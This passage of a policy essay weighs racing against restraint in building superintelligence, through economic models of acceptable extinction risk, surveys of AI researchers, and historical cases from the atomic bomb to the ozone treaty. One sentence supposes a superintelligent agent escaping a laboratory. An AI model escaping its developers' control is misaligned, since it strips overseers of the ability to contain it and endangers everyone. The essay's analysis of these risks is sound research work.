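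Thorstad's conclusion can fail if the danger is temporary. Bostrom thinks the risk might become very low once people have settled other planets and few dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% in each later one, cutting this century's risk to 19% adds an average of 100 centuries to humanity's future. So someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can claim astronomical benefits from prevention only if they also expect the future to be very safe.

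Such a combination is possible but hard to defend with evidence, and it complicates the case against racing. Bostrom expects much of the later safety to come from superintelligence, which could foresee dangers that people would miss. The reasoning that makes survival so valuable is therefore also a reason to build superintelligence. Thorstad's point does not affect the argument based on people alive today. Reducing the chance that AI kills all of them by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, however long humanity survives afterwards.

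### Irreversible losses on both sides

Holding back might also lead to losses that nobody can undo. Besides extinction, Bostrom's existential catastrophes include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the most advanced technology, and futures in which people develop that technology but use it so badly that they permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. A repressive world government could cause either, and Bostrom warns that the strong global controls needed to stop dangerous technologies could help create such a government. The permanent Chinese dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears would therefore belong in the same category as extinction, even if it killed few people.

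If both choices can lead to irreversible losses, irreversibility is not a reason to prefer either one. Suppose, for illustration, that racing would raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 10% but lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 20% to 10%. If life under the dictatorship would be worth 70% of life in a free world, racing gives up 5% of the future's value to save 3%. If it would be worth only 20%, racing saves 8% and looks better. The argument therefore depends on how bad the dictatorship would be, how likely it is and whether it would really last forever. Unlike extinction, a dictatorship might be reversed. People have overthrown many dictatorships whose rulers expected them to last, and although advanced AI might make this much harder, it would still be possible in some of the futures that people fear.

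A delay is easier to judge because people can end it. A developer that waits ten years can still build the system, and may by then know more about how to control it. For someone who counts all later generations, the delay loses almost nothing. Ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" on this scale.

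Counting only people alive today can favor building superintelligence sooner. Some of them will die during a delay from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and those deaths are also irreversible. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can therefore disagree sharply about how long to wait. Some economists have tried to calculate how high the risk must be to justify waiting.

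### Where ethical views agree and where they part

On nearly any ethical view, a developer should count the deaths of everyone its system might kill, not only its owners' losses. The same applies to governments. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if its government counts only its own citizens, it ignores about 96% of the deaths that extinction would cause. On views based on individual rights, the risk is also objectionable because most of these people never agreed to it and nobody could compensate them afterwards. Most views also support testing a system before it can do fatal damage and funding safety research that costs little relative to the number of lives it could save.

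Far fewer views support very large sacrifices for very small reductions in risk. The threshold for mutual restraint, *W*/(*W* + *D*), depends heavily on whose lives people count. If *W*, the value of winning, equals a billion lives saved and *D*, the loss in a catastrophe, is the eight billion people now alive, the threshold is about 11%. If *D* is instead Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the threshold falls to about one in ten million. The second figure assumes that winning does nothing for later generations. If the winner's AI would protect them from other dangers, *W* becomes astronomical too and the threshold rises again.

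Developers who agreed on ethics could still act differently, because they estimate the risk differently. Shulman and Thornley point out that the competitors who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. Suppose five laboratories all accept the 11% threshold but estimate the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The first three would build the system, and if the true risk were 20%, all three would be making a mistake by their own standards.

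## Economic calculations of acceptable risk and delay

The 11% threshold was based on an invented figure of a billion lives for the value of winning. Economists have tried to calculate an acceptable level of risk from evidence about what people pay for their own safety and what they would gain by becoming richer. In these calculations, changing a few assumptions can raise the acceptable risk of AI causing extinction from almost zero to more than 90%.

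### The break-even risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides once whether a society adopts an advanced AI. The AI immediately kills everyone with probability δ and otherwise makes the economy grow much faster. The planner should adopt it if δ is below a break-even level.

The simplest case is one in which the AI makes everyone infinitely rich. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Set today's consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0, and suppose an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A person's well-being in a year is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. This is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. If people would otherwise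 stay as rich as they are now, the planner breaks even when (1 − δ) × 7 = 6, where δ is the probability that the AI causes extinction. This gives a δ of one seventh, or about 14%.

But people would get richer without AI too. Jones assumes normal growth of 2% a year and discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience and half because 1% of people die each year. If AI made people infinitely rich, their well-being would stay at 7, and the future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, well-being starts 1 lower, and the gap shrinks by 2% a year. The gap lowers the value of the future by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. The break-even risk is therefore 25/350, or about 7%. If AI instead raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk is 4.9%.

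The table shows how Jones's results depend on how much an extra dollar is worth to someone who consumes twice as much, and on whether the AI also halves the death rate. In his model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What the AI brings | Dollar worth about half | Dollar worth a quarter | Dollar worth an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
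| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In the first column, well-being rises with wealth almost without limit, so a planner would accept almost any risk of extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume that extra consumption loses value faster. In the other two columns, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a risk of more than one in four. Longer lives justify more risk because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, while extra consumption is worth less and less.

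Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With the middle column's assumption and infinite consumption, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a risk of 14%, compared with 7% for the average American. The companies and governments making the decision are mostly in rich countries, so they may be more cautious than many of the people they affect, at least if they count only the gains in consumption.

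Jones also considers an AI that raises growth to 10% but adds a risk of extinction for every year it runs. Another year is worthwhile if the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life (here 6), is less than the growth rate. With a 1% risk, the product is 6%, so the planner runs the AI. With a 2% risk, it is 12%, so the planner never starts. If an extra dollar loses value slowly, as in the first column, the planner facing a 1% risk runs the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the yearly risk, a number that Jones openly made up.

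Giving more weight to the future can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the break-even risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If the AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would live longer too. The 91% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays constant while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets 50%.

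### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop the AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

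How much a society should spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

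Spending nothing is best if the money reduces the risk too little. To check this, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the society should spend nothing.

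Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Running more simulations would not make the average more reliable, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. The amounts are also far larger than anything the field has handled. For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, while the programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $40 billion a year. Jones makes a convincing case that a 1% risk deserves much more money than it gets, but his percentages can't be used to set a budget.

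### What waiting can teach

The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* has to adopt the AI now or never. Allowing a delay changes the decision considerably. With 10% growth and longer lives, the break-even risk is 29%, so a planner who faces a 20% risk should adopt the AI rather than reject it forever. But on the same assumptions, waiting ten years is better still if it would bring the risk below about 17%. Tom Houlden's extension of the paper allows the planner to pause before deciding. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had hidden some of the best answers. With the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

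In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast a society should adopt a technology whose dangers it learns about over time. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Waiting is especially valuable when the damage is irreversible, because a society that has adopted the technology everywhere cannot use what it learns later.

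Suppose, for example, that a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case it brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes a loss of 25 in each period. By the second period everyone knows whether it is harmful.

| Policy | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now, with no way back | 6 |
| Adopt everywhere now, and withdraw if it proves harmful | 11 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy now, with no way back there | 7.8 |
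| Wait one period, then adopt if harmless | 8 |

The society should adopt the technology at once if it can withdraw it later. If it cannot, waiting is better, even though immediate adoption would also be beneficial on average. If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, it is best to start with a small trial.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. They also find that companies adopt too quickly if they do not pay for all the damage they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

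Their argument fits misuse and other damage that grows as more businesses use AI. It fits extinction less well, because a trial limits the damage only if its effects can be contained. A superintelligent agent that escapes from one laboratory could be as deadly as one in use throughout the economy. Waiting would still be valuable, but anything learned in the meantime would have to come from weaker systems or from theory.

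### The people who die during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, which might cure ageing and disease, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

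Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,000. If they care only about how long they can expect to live, they should accept any risk of catastrophe below 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years gives the same life expectancy as a certain 40 years. Longer lives also raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model, but by less.

That comparison is again between building superintelligence now and never building it. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay deprives those people of the cure. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the delay reduces average life expectancy by about five years, after counting the year people live in the meantime. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds about ten years. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage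 point. Safety researchers might keep lowering the risk that quickly for some time, but probably not for centuries.

Bostrom's more detailed models include discounting, differences in the quality of life, and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as lives get longer. He concludes that people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to those who are worst off makes the best date for superintelligence earlier still. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He accepts that waiting as long as 50 years might be best if people could expect treatments that slow ageing even without superintelligence.

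These calculations count only people who are already alive. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already so long. He later told a reader that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. His earlier work, which counted all later generations, stressed that delay loses an enormous amount of value, but argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions, but citing the 2026 paper as a general case for speed leaves out most of what Bostrom thinks could matter.

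Many existing people would give up some of their own chance of a longer life to protect their children, which favours a longer wait. But as Bostrom points out, they may also want their parents to live long enough to benefit, which favours a shorter one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he might himself live longer if superintelligence arrived sooner.

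The plan to hurry and then pause also requires someone able to pause. A developer whose rivals are a few months behind would have to stop just when it had the most to gain from continuing.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Bostrom's argument for speed is that people die while they wait. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (who later called for an American race against China) argue instead that slower growth can increase the risk of extinction itself. They distinguish two ways in which technology can be dangerous.

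State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year in which nuclear weapons exist. If the risk of extinction at a given level of technology is 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5% over a century and 4.9% over 50 years. Staying at that level forever would make extinction practically certain. Faster progress lowers the total risk if it leads to a safer state.

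Each new technology brings a transition risk. If each of ten new technologies has a 1% chance of killing everyone when someone first develops it, the total risk is 9.6% whether the ten take a decade or a century. The only way to avoid some of that risk is to stop before developing all ten. Developing them twice as fast doesn't change the total risk if it doubles the yearly risk, because the risk lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total roughly doubles.

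Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a richer world to be safer. As people become richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. The risk may then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. The improvement is small, but supporters of a pause would expect a decrease.

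The central result of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) is that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, because they are less likely to benefit from what they invest in now. A society that expects to die out soon therefore has less reason to pay for its own protection, however rich it is.

Building the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, because much of the danger comes from trying something new. Living for decades alongside powerful AI that nobody has fully aligned would be a state risk. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are existing state risks that a safe superintelligence might reduce.

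The argument for speed also assumes either that everything relevant to safety speeds up together or that governments respond well. A race to superintelligence mostly speeds up capability. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while the technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their work is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it does not show that AI companies are moving too slowly.

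### Where the probabilities come from

Economists usually take the risk of extinction from surveys or choose it for illustration. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. It put one of three questions about extinction to each researcher who reached that part:

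- When it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%.
- When it asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 14%.
- When it asked about the same outcome as a result of people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19%.

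The question about loss of control covers only some of the ways in which the outcome in the more general question could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. Mentioning loss of control probably made researchers think of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The 10% that Quartz cites from the 2022 survey is also the median answer to the question about control, while the median for the more general question was 5% that year too.

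From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

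Forecasters who have predicted elections and wars well may still be wrong about AI. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger from AI, though they could have misjudged the speed of AI progress and still be right about the danger.

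If the risk is 0.38%, adopting the AI is worthwhile in every row and column of Jones's table. A 3% risk is acceptable in the middle column but not in the last one, unless the AI also lengthens lives. A 5% risk is just above the middle column's limit for 10% growth. If the AI halves the death rate, even the mean of 19% is below every break-even figure in the table. So an assumption about medicine can matter more than the whole disagreement between superforecasters and AI researchers. The survey answers also don't measure exactly the risk in Jones's calculation, because they include permanent disempowerment and average over futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.

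### One planner and no rival

Jones, Bostrom, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask what would be best if one decision-maker controlled the technology, whereas Gan models a race between three labs. A single decision-maker can refuse to build a dangerous AI and be sure that nobody else will build it, but a company with a determined rival has no such assurance. The break-even risk can therefore serve as a standard for a rule that applies to every developer, but it is a poor prediction of what competitors will do.

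Competitors may also accept more risk than society should because, like the labs in Gan's model, they count only their own share of the loss. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that safety research can therefore increase the danger by making a company willing to deploy. Suppose society should accept a risk of at most 5%, but a company would accept up to 30%. At a risk of 40%, the company does not deploy its system. If safety research then cuts the risk to 25%, the company deploys, and everyone else faces five times the risk society should accept.

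## Historical cases of racing and restraint

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if somebody estimates the danger before building the technology and is willing to stop. American physicists faced this problem during the Second World War, when they asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. After the war, governments tried to put the bomb under international control and failed. Scientists and governments have held back other technologies more successfully, though usually when they had less to gain from them.

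### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of its Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others nearby, the reaction would spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

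Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked the physics. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller. Emil Konopinski later made a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

A fire of this kind can spread only if the reactions heat the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist compared the two rates, assuming the most dangerous value wherever they lacked data. The losses always exceeded the gains, although by a factor of only about 1.6 at about 100 billion degrees. No bomb could have come near that point, because it would have had to heat a ball of air more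 than 50 metres in radius. That would take more energy than a thousand tonnes of uranium could release by fission, and the Hiroshima bomb fissioned only about one kilogram.

Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that a chain reaction in air was impossible. But the three physicists wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable.

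Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument. An atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of a star like the Sun is about 20 million degrees. Even there, one of the main reactions takes millions of years, which is about 10^14 times too slow to cause an explosion. If common elements could react much faster, astronomers would see the effects in stars.

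### The three-in-a-million threshold

Many accounts of the episode say that Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of destroying the Earth. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had talked to Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

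This is weak evidence. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and Bethe later insisted that she had completely misunderstood Compton. In Bethe's view, ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to compare with a limit. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton described a stricter condition, that nobody should ever build the bomb unless the physicists firmly established that it could not explode the air or the sea.

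There is better evidence of how Compton saw the stakes. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. So at least one leader of the project thought extinction would be worse than losing the race. He did not have to act on that belief, because the physicists told him the danger did not exist.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists for checking but criticises how they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that a separate team should have looked for reasons to stop. He also describes a later mistake by scientists at Los Alamos. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to produce an explosion of 5 megatons, but it was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb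 would contribute nothing.

Bethe's margin was so large that an error by a factor of three would not have mattered. But the Castle Bravo scientists had overlooked an entire reaction, and a margin calculated from known reactions does not protect against that kind of mistake. Bethe's comparison with stars was valuable because it was a partly independent check.

The Americans alone could not have removed the danger of igniting the atmosphere, because a German bomb would have carried the same risk. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might get out of control.

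### Racing after the rival had dropped out

Many scientists joined the British and American programmes because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and a secret German project began the following spring. Ord considers the fear reasonable both at the time and in hindsight, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But Germany had largely given up on a bomb by 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just beginning its enormous expansion.

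In late 1944, Allied intelligence officers captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and found strong evidence that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned that Germany had given up. He left on Christmas Eve 1944 and is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

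Rotblat thought many of his colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

The project continued partly because Japan was still fighting, but no longer because of the fear that had started the race. The race also helped create the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British scientists, passed detailed designs to Moscow. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet project after the Potsdam Conference of July and August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

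### Why international control failed in 1946

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the Americans and British tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before an arms race started. Roosevelt showed some interest, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord notes that telling the Soviets would have given away little, because their spies were already learning the secrets.

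Oppenheimer helped write a detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. He and the other consultants thought inspections alone would not work, because a country could secretly use civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility. It would spread those facilities among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system broke down. The United States would give up its bombs in stages.

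President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. In June, Baruch described the decision as one "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts ("the quick" are the living). But he had changed the plan to add swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto, and to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its nuclear resources at the start. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, with each government punishing its own violators. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

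Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find so many causes for this failure that removing any one of them would probably not have saved the plan. One obstacle was the order of the steps. If the Soviet Union revealed its mines and laboratories first, the United States could withdraw with both the information and its bombs. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could withdraw. Smaller steps would have helped only a little, because information can't be taken back once it is revealed.

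Inspections created a similar problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bomber crews where to strike. The Soviet Union had some reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured attacking before it could build a bomb. They did not get their way, partly because military planners didn't know where the targets were.

Neither side wanted an agreement enough to accept these risks. One American war plan assumed the US monopoly on atomic weapons would probably last until 1956, and Groves dismissed Soviet industry as hopelessly backward. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

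Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different political circumstances could have produced an agreement. They warn that this was a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The failure shows that fear of a catastrophe was not enough, even a year after two bombs had destroyed two cities, but one case does not prove that international control of a dangerous technology is impossible. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a post on the personal blog Signore Galilei, suggests that targeted partial measures may be more feasible than a single world monopoly, and governments did later turn to such measures.

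### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led Teller and others to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. The eight members who met in October all opposed the programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years.

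Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", because its power had no obvious limit and it would mainly kill civilians. They wanted the United States to set an example by never building it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, but wanted the government to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from far away. If the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

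This proposal was stronger than Baruch's in two respects. Each side could check on the other without entering its territory, and the United States would keep a substitute powerful enough to deter an attack. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the country could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly. In January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he ordered the work to continue.

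The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. If so, American restraint alone would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back. But the physicist Herbert York, who first directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that delaying the American hydrogen bomb would have been fairly safe. In 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one it dropped on Hiroshima, and York thought the country could have responded to a Soviet hydrogen bomb in time. The United States might therefore have tested Soviet intentions at modest risk, though nobody can know what Stalin or his successors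 would have done.

### What later arms control achieved

The two countries eventually agreed on limits. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect violations fairly easily, but they still allowed underground tests. That year, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and partly because the United States promised to defend its allies.

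The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited the growth of missile forces, and each side used satellites to count the other's missiles. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI concedes that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals but credits them with preparing the way for treaties that did. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each country watched the gates of the other's factories. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s.

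These treaties reduced the danger without ending the race. The last one to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. The treaties also came after both sides had enough well-protected weapons to retaliate against any attack, so each could give up a few hundred warheads with little loss of security.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause among colleagues

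In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new toxin genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and to stop combining bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

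The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

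The scientists gave up very little, since they could do other experiments and return to the postponed ones later. No inspectors checked on them, but the field was small, its members knew one another, and a scientist who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish how it was made. Berg later said that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium.

Compliance became harder once money and fame were at stake. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the gene for rat insulin and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified DNA. In 2008, Berg warned that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach in a field that companies already dominated, as they now dominate AI.

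### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own soldiers. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons.

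The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

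In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could not easily prove that it had ended its own programme.

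Most countries seem to have kept to the ban on biological weapons, and no government openly defends having them. So a treaty can have some effect without inspections if the weapon is not very useful to most countries. However, the ban did not stop a determined rival. Laboratories that make vaccines can use much of the same equipment as laboratories that make weapons, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and might expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies.

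### Ozone: a ban with a substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Industry disputed the theory for years. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

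Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. They soon changed this to a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely finished by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and help with the cost. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the Montreal Protocol required little sacrifice. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, could sell replacements, and strict rules for all producers would create a market for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated, in figures used by the economist Scott Barrett in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that the agreement would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing cancer deaths. Even if the country had acted alone, the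 benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the United States was therefore better off holding back whatever other countries did.

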